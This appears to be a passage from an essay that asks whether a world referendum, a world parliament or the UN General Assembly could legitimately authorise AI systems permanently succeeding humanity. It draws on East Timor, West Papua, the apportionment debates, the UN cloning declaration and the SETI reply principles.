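- Seven percent of adults have no identity papers and cannot register, which spreads the World Bank's 400 million evenly across the world.

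Democracies then have 1.54 billion adults, of whom about 1.4 billion, or one adult in four worldwide, could register and vote freely. The last column below shows how many would vote at India's turnout of 66 percent.

| Whose votes count as free | Adults | Able to register | Likely votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in democracies | 1.5 billion | 1.4 billion | 0.9 billion |
| People in democracies, plus India | 2.5 billion | 2.4 billion | 1.6 billion |
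| People in democracies and all electoral autocracies | 4.2 billion | 3.9 billion | 2.6 billion |
| Everyone | 5.8 billion | 5.4 billion | 3.6 billion |

India makes the largest difference. V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy, so the best evidence that a huge vote is practical comes from a country whose elections don't meet V-Dem's standard for being free. Someone could reasonably disagree with this classification, since India's governing party lost its parliamentary majority in the same election. Even counting India as free, using its registered electorate as the table does, the free electorate is only 41 percent of the world's adults. Adding Indonesia and Mexico, which Nord and colleagues place close to the line between autocracy and democracy, would bring it to about 46 percent.

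If organisers included everyone, governments that control how their citizens vote could sway the result. Suppose the governments of all the closed autocracies wanted succession and reported 1.6 billion yes votes, a 99 percent turnout with none against. If turnout elsewhere matched India's, succession would then need only about a fifth of the remaining votes for a simple majority. These governments are unlikely to all agree, but China alone has most of their combined population.

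Leaving those countries out would be worse in another way, because people who already have no say in their own government would also have no say in a decision about humanity's future that would affect them too.

### East Timor and West Papua

The estimate counts people living under autocracies as unable to vote freely, but East Timor is a partial counterexample. Indonesia invaded the territory in 1975 and still occupied it in 1999, when it agreed with Portugal, the former colonial power, to let the UN run a vote on the territory's future. The UN mission registered about 452,000 people, including exiles in several countries, and counted the ballots centrally so that nobody could tell how a particular district had voted. Armed militias backed by the Indonesian army tried to frighten people away, but 98.6 percent of registered voters took part on 30 August. The result was 78.5 percent against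 autonomy within Indonesia, which opened the way to independence.

East Timor's 1999 referendum showed that people under military occupation can vote freely if an outside body controls the ballot. But the agreement to hold the vote had left security to Indonesia, and afterward militias and Indonesian soldiers burned much of the territory and drove most of its people from their homes. They killed more than a thousand people that year. The result took effect only because an Australian-led force arrived three weeks after the vote and Indonesia gave way.

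East Timor was also tiny. The UN sent around a thousand international staff, or one for every 450 voters. At that ratio, covering the 4.3 billion adults who live in autocracies would take more than nine million staff. Every one of those governments would also have to let them in, as Indonesia did under heavy international pressure.

Thirty years earlier Indonesia had been under much less pressure. In 1962 the Netherlands agreed to give up western New Guinea, now usually called West Papua, and the treaty promised its people an act of self-determination in which all adults could take part. Indonesia, which governed the territory from 1963, decided that one person, one vote was unsuitable there. In 1969 it convened councils of about 1,025 representatives for a population of roughly 800,000. Nearly all the representatives were men, and Indonesian officials had helped to select them. They gave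 their answer publicly, in front of the authorities, and every council unanimously chose Indonesia.

The UN's role in West Papua's "Act of Free Choice" was to advise and assist. Its envoy, Fernando Ortiz Sanz, suggested ordinary voting at least in the towns, but Indonesia refused. He reported reservations about the government's tight political control. The General Assembly still took note of the result by 84 votes to none, with 30 abstentions. West Papua is still part of Indonesia, and many Papuans have never accepted that the result was their choice.

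The UN's involvement did not make the West Papuan result legitimate. In East Timor the UN controlled the roll, the ballot papers and the count, while in West Papua it watched only part of a procedure that an interested party had designed. The unanimous result in West Papua should also have been a warning, since large populations rarely agree on anything without coercion. A world referendum on succession would risk repeating the West Papuan arrangement, with AI companies or powerful governments choosing the participants and the UN confirming that the meeting took place.

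### Why UN surveys are not votes

The UN has already asked millions of people about the world's future, and has sometimes described this as voting. Its MY World survey, which began before the current development goals, invited everyone on Earth to "vote" for six of sixteen priorities and eventually gathered nearly ten million responses. Lieberman (2013), in *Myworld2015 the challenge of democratic global governance and prioritizing development goals*, pointed out that only people's honour stopped them from voting twice, and that the website did not make clear how anyone would tally or interpret the votes.

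The Peoples' Climate Vote, which the UN Development Programme ran with the University of Oxford, used better methods. The first round, published in 2021, reached 1.2 million people in 50 countries, mostly through ads in mobile games. For the second, in 2024, interviewers telephoned about 73,000 people in 77 countries that are home to most of the world's population. Four in five of them wanted their governments to do more about climate change.

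The second round had far fewer respondents but was the better survey, because calling people at random gives a fairer picture of opinion than waiting for players to tap on an advertisement. However, it was no closer to being a vote. In a vote, everyone entitled to take part can do so, each person counts once, and a rule fixed beforehand turns the answers into a decision. People outside the survey who disagreed with the 73,000 respondents could not cast a ballot of their own. The respondents gave their opinions in a few minutes, without a campaign and with no reason to think their answers would decide anything.

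Volunteering to take part doesn't fix this. An online project called the Global Vote lets people cast unofficial votes in other countries' elections, and drew more than 100,000 participants for one American election (Good Country's *Why don't you say how many people actually voted?*). Its organiser admits that participants are self-selecting and calls their participation symbolic. A good survey could still be useful before a decision on succession, for example by showing that most people oppose or do not understand it. But approval by 80 percent of a perfect sample would be evidence about perceived legitimacy, not authorisation for the decision.

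### What turnout and what wording?

A threshold based on votes cast lets a small share of the electorate decide for everyone when turnout is low. Some countries therefore require a minimum turnout, but that gives opponents a reason to stay at home. Under a 50 percent minimum, a proposal supported by 45 percent of the electorate and opposed by 10 percent passes if both groups vote, but fails if the opponents stay at home.

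A better rule for succession would require yes votes from a fixed share of all adults. Each side's share of adults is its share of the vote multiplied by turnout. Measured this way, about 77 percent of registered voters in East Timor rejected autonomy. At India's turnout, even a unanimous yes would fall just short of two thirds of registered voters. Staying at home would have the same effect as voting no. That would be harsh for an urgent law, but it is reasonable here because a failed vote leaves the question open.

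Under this rule, a world referendum could not authorise succession at present. Only 25 percent of the world's adults could vote freely, or 41 percent counting India, so they would fall short of a majority of all adults even if they all voted yes. The rule also leaves out 2.5 billion children. A vote to refuse or postpone succession would need less support.

Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* responds to this kind of objection. It concedes that a global constitution for AI drawn from an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy, but points out that constitutions people now accept began with exclusions at least as serious. This is a good argument for starting with imperfect rules that people can amend, as women and the poor did once they had won the vote. It doesn't apply to a vote on succession, because nobody could amend a decision in favor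 of it.

The wording would matter as much as the numbers. Morales's campaign shows how quickly other causes can be added to a question. By the time Bolivia presented its revised version to the UN, the first question asked people to change the capitalist model, restore harmony with nature and respect the rights of Mother Earth, all with a single yes or no. A shop owner who cared about nature but wanted to keep capitalism could not express both views. According to Mackinnon, Joel Marsden, who co-chaired the working group, warned that only questions acceptable to bodies like the European Union could use existing election machinery. This might discourage loaded questions, but it would also let whoever owned the machinery veto fair ones.

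A question about AI would have to describe risks that experts dispute. In *Should we build ASI*, Kruger imagines a world vote on artificial superintelligence, decided by simple majority, in which experts are confident of a 90 percent chance of utopia and a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. This is clear as a thought experiment, but on a real ballot, changing the 10 to a 2 or a 40 could change the result, and whoever chose the number would have more influence than a billion voters. Such forecasts should therefore be left out of the ballot question and debated during the campaign.

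The ballot question should also specify the outcome. "Should AI systems permanently take humanity's place?" covers both extinction and a comfortable life under AI rule, and many people who would consider living under AI rule would reject extinction. Organisers would have to ask about each separately, state plainly that nobody could reverse a yes vote, and say that a failed vote would change nothing.

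East Timor's ballot was mostly well designed. Voters could accept autonomy within Indonesia or reject it, and the ballot stated that rejection would lead to separation. They had some reason to believe this because Indonesia, Portugal and the UN had already agreed in writing what would follow each result, and other states could press Indonesia to keep its word. A ballot on whether AI systems should succeed humanity might include a promise that they would treat the remaining humans kindly, but after a yes vote no human institution would have the power to enforce it.

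## Could a world parliament decide for everyone?

In a world parliament, representatives of people everywhere would debate and vote. They could hear evidence, change a proposal's wording and look for a compromise, whereas the question in a referendum is fixed before anyone votes. Proposals differ most in how much power the parliament would have. A world federation would make laws that bind individuals, and would have an army to enforce them. A more limited elected parliament would legislate only on global matters such as climate change, while a UN parliamentary assembly would begin by giving advice.

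### From world republic to advisory assembly

World federation had some mainstream support after the atomic bombings of 1945. The US House of Representatives debated a resolution on it in 1949 and the Senate another in 1950, according to Pointer (2019). The most complete plan came from a committee led by Robert Hutchins, chancellor of the University of Chicago. Its *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) proposed a Federal Republic of the World with its own armed forces, taxes, bank and courts. National governments would surrender their arms to it.

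Voters would elect one delegate per million people to a Federal Convention, which would meet for thirty days every third year. At today's population it would have about 8,200 members. The Convention would elect a president and a Council of 99, which would make the laws. Each of nine world regions would get nine Council seats and the other 18 could go to people from anywhere, so seats would barely depend on population. India could be a region by itself, with the same nine seats as the region around the United States, which has less than a quarter as many people. A majority of fifty councillors could make law for eight billion people unless the president vetoed it. Wofford (1955), in *One Worlders*, reported that the drafters meant their text only as a seed that might "take a thousand years to grow".

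In 2000 and 2001, the legal scholars Richard Falk and Andrew Strauss proposed a global assembly that twenty or thirty willing countries could set up by treaty, without amending the UN Charter or waiting for the great powers. Citizens of those countries would elect it directly. It would mostly give advice at first, but Falk and Strauss expected it to gain authority as more countries joined, since governments would find it awkward to ignore the only world body that voters had elected.

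The Campaign for a United Nations Parliamentary Assembly, which began in 2007, proposes starting with a body that the General Assembly could create under its existing powers and that national parliaments could fill with their own members. Direct elections and further powers would come later. In *A World Parliament* (2018), Jo Leinen, a German member of the European Parliament, and Andreas Bummel of Democracy Without Borders want such an assembly to grow into a world legislature with two chambers, one for citizens and one for states, that passes binding laws on global matters.

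Only a parliament near the federal end of this range could make a binding decision on succession. The advisory assembly is much easier to set up, but governments could ignore its vote.

### Tennessee elects delegates to the world

American voters have chosen world representatives at least once. In the late 1940s Henry Usborne, a Labour member of the British Parliament, promoted an unofficial assembly in Geneva to write a world constitution. *Plan for Representation in World Constituent Assembly at Geneva, 1950*, by the Nashville lawyer Fyke Farmer, set out how Americans could take part. It gave the United States 131 delegates, one per million people, including three for Tennessee. It also included a model bill that would let each state use its ordinary polling places. The bill barred members of Congress from standing, because their jobs tied them to official policy, and let people vote without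 paying a poll tax, which some southern states still used to keep poor and Black citizens from voting.

Tennessee passed a law and held the election in 1950. Wofford says that the state sent two delegates to Geneva, and that the meeting drew little notice because attendance was poor. About 500 people from 45 countries came, but few had been elected. At one delegate per million people, the world's population of 2.5 billion should have sent 2,500 delegates. Tennessee had about 0.1 percent of that population.

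The election shows that an ordinary state can elect world representatives using its existing election system. But Farmer did not think that being elected gave delegates the power to bind anyone. Under his plan, the constitution they wrote would have no legal force in the United States until Americans, and the people of enough other countries, had ratified it. If even the movement's supporters wanted a second decision by the people before creating a world government, a parliament would need at least that before ending human government altogether.

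### How many seats should each country get?

Giving every state the same number of seats is simple, but it leaves people in different states with very unequal voting power. The National Guardian (1950) reprinted a 1946 passage in which the columnist Walter Lippmann complained that under such a rule a citizen of Cuba had as much voting power as 28 Americans or more than 60 Chinese. The Chicago draft's rule for its Convention removes this inequality by allotting seats in proportion to population, so a state of 1.4 billion people gets 1,000 times as many seats as a state of 1.4 million.

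The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed a rule in between, also in 1946, under which a country's seats rise with the square root of its population. He imagined that each country's representatives vote as a block for whatever the national majority wants, so a citizen affects the result only if everyone else in the country splits evenly. If *N* citizens vote independently, as if each were tossing a coin, the probability of an even split is about √(2/(π*N*)), or about 1 in 1,500 for a country of 1.4 million voters and 1 in 47,000 for a country of 1.4 billion. The larger country has 1,000 times as many voters, but each is only about 32 times less likely to affect the result, so Penrose's rule gives that country about 32 times as many seats.

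| Rule | Seats for a state of 1.4 billion, if a state of 1.4 million has one | People per seat in the larger state | What the rule protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal population weight | 1,000 | 1.4 million | The equality of individual people |
| Penrose's square root | About 32 | About 44 million | Citizens' equal influence when countries vote as blocks |
| Equal states | 1 | 1.4 billion | The independence of small states |

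Real voters influence one another, which violates Penrose's assumption that they vote independently. His calculation also assumes that each country's representatives vote as a block, which a parliament is supposed to avoid. If Indian and Brazilian socialists vote together against Indian and Brazilian conservatives, the calculation no longer applies, and Penrose's rule is just a compromise that favours small countries.

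At current populations, allocating seats in proportion to population would give just over half of them to seven countries: India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. If their members agreed, they could outvote everyone else. The square-root rule would cut the combined share of China and India from 35 percent to about 9 percent, but smaller states could then form a majority while representing only a fifth of humanity. Under that rule, even a two-thirds majority of seats could represent as little as a third of the world's people. A vote on succession would therefore have to pass under both kinds of count, as the two chambers in Leinen and Bummel's design would allow.

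This would still not guarantee that most voters agreed with a law. If members win their districts with slightly more than half the vote, and slightly more than half the members support the law, little more than a quarter of voters may have voted for those members.

### Do people want a world government?

In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) tested whether the public would reject a world government, as people who dismiss the idea often assume. Between 2017 and 2021, they surveyed more than 42,000 people online in 17 countries, which are home to 54 percent of the world's population. They matched each national sample to the country's population by age, gender and region, and usually by education too.

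Respondents to the survey were randomly assigned to groups, and each group read about a different version of a world government. One version had no details. Another was "democratic", with people worldwide represented through free and fair elections or other kinds of participation. A third had the right and the power to deal with global issues like climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. Other groups read about a government that would deal with COVID-19, or one that was both democratic and limited to global problems. Respondents answered on a six-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no neutral option.

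| Version of world government | Support, counting countries equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Focused on global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Focused on COVID-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic, focused on global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic, focused on COVID-19 | 72% | 74% |

Because the groups were random, the wording must have caused most of the difference between 48 and 69 percent. The COVID-19 results are harder to compare because only the ten countries in the 2021 round received those versions, and the three most sceptical countries were not among them. *Citizens Worldwide (Including Australia) Support a Democratic World Government*, the researchers' own summary, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that 53 percent of Australian respondents opposed a world government described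 without details, but 71 percent supported a democratic one.

The version that was both democratic and focused on global issues won a majority in every country surveyed except the United States, where 45 percent supported it. Support was 56 percent in Russia, 58 percent in Argentina, and between 75 and 82 percent in Egypt, India, Kenya, Indonesia, South Korea, Colombia and Hungary. People in populous, poor, weak or unfree countries tended to be more supportive. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people there hope for more influence, or for freedoms their own governments deny them.

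This is good evidence that a world parliament would not be unpopular everywhere. Much of the support is mild, though. In South Korea, 76 percent supported the full version, but only 8 percent strongly. Respondents also read no arguments against the idea, and a campaign about taxes and foreign judges might change their minds.

The survey gives even less reason to think that people would trust a world parliament with succession. The full version of the question described a government with limited powers and didn't suggest that it might do anything permanent. Adding a few words about democracy and global issues raised support by about 20 points, so mentioning the replacement of humanity could presumably lower it by at least as much.

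### Can the world be one democracy?

Critics doubt that the world has the kind of public a parliament needs. Voters in one country can usually follow the same debates and parties, and they may trust their opponents enough to accept losing, but no newspaper, party or language reaches most of humanity.

The political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi answered part of this objection in *Is Global Democracy Possible?* (2011). He looked for democracies that lacked conditions scholars often consider necessary, such as wealth and cultural similarity, and found enough of them to conclude that none of these conditions is strictly necessary. India, for instance, held free elections for decades while it was poor, vast and multilingual. Ghassim and Pauli also cite his later work with Thomas Hale to argue that people do not necessarily agree with their compatriots more than with foreigners. If so, members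 of a world parliament might divide along political lines, as members of national parliaments do, and not simply by country.

Koenig-Archibugi's argument shows that a world democracy is possible, but not that its losers would accept an irreversible decision.

Unfree elections are a more immediate problem. About three quarters of humanity live under autocracies, so if seats were allocated by population, governments that do not allow free elections could control most of them. Falk and Strauss would avoid this by starting with countries that agree to hold proper elections. Their assembly would have a better claim to speak for its own voters, but it would have no claim to speak for people in China, who would have no members in it.

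David Held and Daniele Archibugi, the best-known advocates of "cosmopolitan democracy", would build global institutions gradually alongside national ones, without waiting for every state to become democratic. They hope each kind of institution would help to democratise the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that billions of people in undemocratic states would still have no part in shaping the common rules. Their exclusion matters more for succession than for a carbon tax, which they could help to revise once they were free.

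### The danger of a world tyranny

Immanuel Kant warned in 1795 that a world government could turn into a "soulless despotism", and Ghassim and Pauli note that John Rawls and others have repeated the warning. When one country falls under a tyrant, people can flee abroad, exiles can organise, and other governments can put pressure on the regime. Nobody could flee a world tyranny, and no free country would be left to help. According to an essay published by the World Government Research Network, states also have a reason to govern better because they compete for trade, investment and skilled workers, whereas a world government would have no competitors.

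Hutchins and his colleagues wanted the powers in the Chicago draft to keep the peace, but a president with enough allies could use them to silence half the world. The federation would be "indivisible", so no country could leave. A Chamber of Guardians would control the federal armed forces and decide how many weapons each country could keep. In an emergency, two thirds of the Council and of the judges could suspend free speech and the right to travel for six months at a time, with no limit on renewals. If a region rebelled, or if most of the Guardians expected it to rebel soon, its own Guardians would lose their seats unless all the others voted to keep them.

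The political philosopher Robert Goodin considers the tyranny objection out of date. As Ghassim and Pauli report, he argues that a single government ruling the whole world is "simply not on the table". Held instead wanted regional and global institutions to complement states without a general reduction in their powers, so that people would have several governments, none with power over everything. The political scientist Daniel Deudney proposes an even narrower union, in which states restrain one another's most dangerous weapons.

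These designs reduce the danger of tyranny by keeping power away from the centre. But this also means that the parliament could not authorise succession, because a body that isn't allowed to run a country's schools could hardly have the right to end that country's future.

In *Global Democracy* (2008), the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö argued for a sovereign world parliament because he thought looser arrangements could not stop wars or protect the environment. In *From Despotism to Democracy* (2023), he fears that democratic reform is too slow for the climate crisis and accepts that a world government might have to begin as a despotism and become democratic later.

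Many readers will find Tännsjö's argument reckless, since despots seldom give up power when they are supposed to. But even this argument relies on people surviving the despotism with some ability to replace it. If a parliament gave AI systems permanent control, people could not bring about the later, democratic stage.

### Could lawmakers vote away the voters?

Even a world parliament with free elections, a fair allocation of seats and full power to make law might not have the right to choose succession, because its members would hold power on behalf of the voters their decision would remove.

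John Locke argued in 1689 that people give a legislature power for their own preservation, so it can "never have a right to destroy, enslave, or designedly to impoverish the subjects". A vote for extinction would break this limit. He also held that legislators may not hand the power of making laws to someone else, because the people gave it to them specifically. This would rule out a permanent handover to AI.

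A defender of succession could reply that parliaments have abolished themselves before. In August 1990 the East German parliament voted by 294 to 62 to join West Germany. Voters had elected it five months earlier in a free election that was largely about unification, so most people regarded the decision as legitimate. But East Germans could still vote afterward. In December they helped elect the united country's parliament, and could vote against the politicians who had arranged the merger. This case supports a parliament's right to merge its electorate into another, but not a right to leave no electorate at all.

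Parliaments can also give power away under duress. In March 1933 the German Reichstag voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The vote easily exceeded the required two thirds, partly because the police had arrested many Communist members and driven others into hiding. A high threshold in a parliament protects voters only if members are free to vote no. A few hundred members are also easier to threaten, bribe or mislead than several billion voters.

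Under the Chicago draft, an ordinary law for succession would probably fail, since the Supreme Court could strike down any law that contradicts the constitution's basic principles. These include the advancement of humanity and a duty to serve "the living" and "those to come". However, two thirds of the Council, the judges and the Convention could amend the constitution, including its basic principles, without a popular vote.

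Some courts have closed this kind of gap. In 1973 India's Supreme Court ruled, by seven judges to six, that the Indian parliament may amend any part of the constitution but may not destroy its basic structure. It reasoned that amending a constitution implies that the constitution will still exist afterwards. A world court could similarly rule that a world parliament may not destroy the community it governs, because making laws implies that the community will go on living under them. This would be a sensible rule, but a weak safeguard if it depended on a single judge's vote, as it did in India.

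Parties could seek a mandate for succession by campaigning for it in a world election. But people might vote for such a party because they wanted lower taxes or an end to a war. Asking voters about succession separately would turn the election into a referendum, with all the problems of holding one worldwide. A parliament could more easily claim a mandate to ban or delay AI systems that might replace humanity, because voters who disliked that law could elect members to repeal it.

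## Does the United Nations General Assembly speak for humanity?

The United Nations General Assembly has met every year since 1946. All 193 members of the United Nations (UN) sit in it, and more than 99 percent of the world's people live in those countries. Most of the rest live in Taiwan. A government that wanted the world's approval for succession, or help in preventing it, would probably go to the General Assembly first.

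### What the Assembly can do

Chapter IV of the United Nations Charter, the UN's founding treaty, lets the Assembly discuss any question within the Charter's scope and make recommendations, which members can ignore. The Assembly's binding powers mostly concern the running of the UN itself. It approves the budget and decides what each member must pay, and a member that falls two years behind can lose its vote. It also elects the members of other UN bodies and can create new ones.

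A resolution for or against succession would therefore not oblige anyone to submit or any AI company to stop work. One in favour might also be unlawful. The Charter's preamble begins with a promise to save "succeeding generations" from war, and a lawyer could argue that recommending an end to those generations is outside the Charter's scope.

The Security Council can make decisions that all UN members must follow. It has fifteen members, five of which (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto a decision. When a question of peace and security requires action, the Assembly must refer it to the Council. The Assembly also must not make recommendations on a dispute that the Council is handling, unless the Council asks it to. States have loosened this second rule in practice. Since 1950 the Assembly has sometimes met in emergency session after a veto and recommended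 measures, but these recommendations were not binding.

Giving the General Assembly more power would require amending the UN Charter, and all five permanent members of the Security Council would have to ratify the change. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, so neither the Council nor a stronger Assembly could restrain them unless both governments agreed.

### How a recommendation can become law

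Some Assembly resolutions have led to treaties. In 1963 the Assembly adopted a declaration of legal principles for outer space, and in 1967 states put most of those principles into the Outer Space Treaty.

Resolutions can also be evidence of customary law, the rules that states follow because they believe they must. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, confirmed this in its 1996 opinion on whether nuclear weapons are legal, and said that the strength of the evidence depends on a resolution's wording and how states adopted it. The Assembly had condemned nuclear weapons many times, but the court found that this did not prove a customary rule against them, partly because many states had voted against the resolutions or abstained. A unanimous resolution against succession could therefore carry some legal weight, but a divided one would carry little.

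The General Assembly's decisions can carry legal weight without being enforced. In 1966 the Assembly ended South Africa's right to govern the territory that is now Namibia, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice confirmed that South Africa had to leave, but it stayed until 1990.

### Nine percent of humanity could win a vote

Each member has one vote. Decisions on important questions need the votes of two thirds of the members "present and voting", so abstentions don't count. If all 193 members voted yes or no, 129 yes votes would be enough. The table uses 2026 populations from Worldometer's *Population by country* and the world total of 8.30 billion from INED's *All countries*, both of which rely on UN estimates.

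| Group of members | People | Share of humanity | If all 193 members voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 smallest | 78 million | 0.9% | They could block a two-thirds vote |
| 97 smallest | 285 million | 3.4% | They could win a simple majority vote |
| 129 smallest | 727 million | 8.8% | They could win a two-thirds vote |
| 64 largest | 7.5 billion | 91% | They could lose a two-thirds vote |
| 7 largest | 4.2 billion | 51% | They could lose by 186 votes to 7 |

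India has about 158,000 times as many people as Tuvalu, but each country has one vote in the General Assembly. A two-thirds majority there is therefore not evidence that most people agree, or even that the governments of most of the world's people do. The smallest members are unlikely to vote together, however, since they include Cuba, Israel, Monaco and Somalia.

Absences can lower the number further. The Assembly's rules require a majority of members, or 97, to be present for a decision. If only 97 voted, a two-thirds majority would take 65 votes, and the 65 least populous members together have fewer people than Germany.

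A vote on succession also might not need a two-thirds majority. The Charter requires one for a list of important questions, including peace and security, the budget and the admission of members, but the Assembly can add to the list by a simple majority. In 1961 a majority did this to make it harder for the government in Beijing to take China's seat from the government in Taiwan. In 1970 Beijing's supporters won by 51 votes to 49 but fell short of two thirds. The next year a majority declined to apply the two-thirds rule, and Beijing took the seat, although by then its supporters had two thirds anyway. A simple majority could likewise choose the threshold for succession, knowing how the vote was likely to go.

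### The declaration on human cloning

The Assembly has already voted on whether scientists may clone human beings, a question about the future of human nature. According to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, a history of the talks, the Assembly set up a committee in December 2001 to consider a treaty. All members could take part, and the committee began by hearing from five experts.

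The planned treaty was about reproductive cloning, which produces a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else. Hardly any government defended this, but governments disagreed about therapeutic cloning, in which scientists create an embryo, take stem cells from it for research or treatment, and destroy it. Costa Rica, the United States and 43 other countries wanted to ban both kinds. Belgium, China, the United Kingdom and 11 others wanted to ban reproductive cloning and let each country decide about therapeutic cloning.

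In November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to put the subject off for two years. The Assembly's legal committee, on which every member sits, agreed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. The full Assembly then shortened the delay to one year. By late 2004 members still had not agreed on a treaty, so the committee turned to an Italian proposal for a non-binding declaration.

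The Assembly adopted its declaration on human cloning on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 members abstaining and 36 absent, according to Scoop's *General Assembly Approves Declaration Banning All Forms Of Cloning*. The declaration calls on states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. It also calls on them to prohibit genetic engineering that may be contrary to human dignity, and to prevent the exploitation of women.

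Governments interpreted the words "inasmuch as" differently. The United Nations press release *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) summarises how they explained their votes in the committee three weeks earlier. The Russian delegate voted yes and hoped that states would still allow therapeutic cloning where it did not harm human dignity. The British delegate voted no because people could read the same words as a call for a total ban.

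Other votes had little to do with cloning. Norway and Canada had banned both kinds at home but voted no, Norway because it saw no merit in a non-binding declaration. Turkey explained that the Islamic countries had abstained because they wanted consensus and regretted having to vote. The totals are therefore a poor guide to what governments thought about cloning, and they don't show what citizens thought.

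Yes votes made up 71 percent of those cast, enough to pass even under a two-thirds rule. But the 84 countries that voted yes were only 44 percent of the 191 members at the time. Seven more governments later told the UN that they had meant to vote yes, but their votes would still have left the total below half. At today's populations, the countries that voted yes have about 25 percent of the world's people, and those that voted no have about 45 percent, mainly because they include India and China. The declaration would have failed under a rule requiring a majority of both states and people.

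Supporters treated the General Assembly's vote on human cloning as the judgment of the world. President George W. Bush said that the international community had "now spoken clearly", according to Fox News (2015). *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms of Human Cloning*, by the campaign group C-Fam, quotes a delegate who claimed "undeniable moral and political authority" for the declaration. Yet Belgium, China and Sweden said they were not bound by it, and the United Kingdom, South Korea and the Netherlands promised to continue with therapeutic cloning. No worldwide treaty followed, and countries still set their own rules.

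The declaration gave supporters of a ban something to cite at home, but the Assembly missed a larger opportunity. United Nations summaries of the debate show that delegates from France, Singapore and elsewhere thought everyone agreed on banning reproductive cloning. The Assembly never recorded that agreement separately because the sponsors had combined it with a question on which countries were deeply divided. The same could happen with succession. Nearly every government might agree that AI should not replace humanity, yet split over a resolution that also covered military AI or the regulation of AI companies.

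### Who would reply to a message from space?

If astronomers detected a signal from an extraterrestrial civilisation, someone would have to decide whether to reply. A reply, like succession, could not be undone. The International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental body of space experts, has published principles on the subject since 1989.

In the International Academy of Astronautics' *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995), the Academy's committee on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence proposed a procedure:

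1. All interested states may join consultations, in the UN's committee on outer space and elsewhere, that aim for recommendations by consensus.
2. The General Assembly considers making the decision, including what the message should contain.
3. The public can read the message before anyone sends it.
4. Any message goes out on behalf of all humankind, and no state sends one of its own before the consultations have taken place.

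The latest version of the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) dates from 1 June 2026. Under it, astronomers who confirm a detection should tell the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General, and should not reply until consultations have taken place through the UN "and other broadly representative international bodies". In its press release, the academy (2026) describes the reply as a decision that belongs to all of humanity.

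The new version no longer names the Assembly as the body that might decide, and it names no replacement. It leaves the procedure for the consultations to a separate agreement that does not exist yet. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that the drafters invited more than 350 people to comment on a draft in August 2025 and received 30 responses. The clause about replying was among the most disputed. The drafters strengthened it in 2024, then offered a milder alternative, and later settled on the present wording. A few dozen specialists can reasonably write a code of conduct for their own profession, but they could not decide for everyone whether to reply, and the Academy does not suggest that they could.

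The principles show that people can agree to wait without first agreeing on who should decide. Such an agreement would be useful for succession too, since waiting keeps the question open. But astronomers have little to lose by waiting for permission to reply, whereas an AI company that waits may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. The principles are also voluntary and do not cover messages sent before any detection, so anyone with a powerful enough transmitter could send one today without asking the UN.

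### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the Assembly decided by consensus, without a vote, to create two bodies to work on AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks without telling governments which policies to adopt. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). It warned that if governments wait for clear evidence on AI, it may be too late to act. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, added that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

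The panel's authority is limited to evidence of this kind. Its members can estimate how likely a loss of control is, but their expertise gives them no right to accept that risk on everyone's behalf.

Even that limited role depends on governments trusting the panel. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. The panel may lose its authority if it leans too far towards either.

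The Global Dialogue is a meeting with no power to make rules. Governments, technology companies, academics and campaign groups attended its first session, held over two days in Geneva in July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). New co-chairs are preparing the second session, due in New York in 2027, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges them to organise the discussions around the panel's findings.

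A Dialogue session could show anyone planning a resolution which governments would oppose succession and why, but it could not authorise or forbid anything. Companies that build AI also attend. Their technical knowledge is useful in a discussion, but they would have a conflict of interest if the Dialogue ever gained the power to decide.

### Letting citizens put a question on the agenda

Ordinary people have no formal way to place a subject before the Assembly. In 2019 the campaign groups Democracy Without Borders, Democracy International and CIVICUS proposed a UN World Citizens' Initiative to give them one. If enough people in enough countries signed a petition, the Assembly or the Security Council would have to add its subject to the agenda, and the organisers could present their case. The campaigners have suggested a target of five million signatures.

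The European Union has had a similar procedure since 2012. The European Commission must consider any proposal that gets one million signatures, with minimum numbers from at least seven member countries. It can refuse to act, and usually has.

In the UN version, a new body would register petitions and check signatures. The Assembly could create it under Article 22 of the Charter, which allows whatever subsidiary bodies the Assembly needs for its work. Supporters of an elected UN assembly rely on the same article. Article 21 lets the Assembly make its own rules of procedure, so it could promise to take up any petition that qualified. None of this would require amending the Charter, and no country could veto it. Funding the body would need a two-thirds vote, because the Charter classes budgetary questions as "important".

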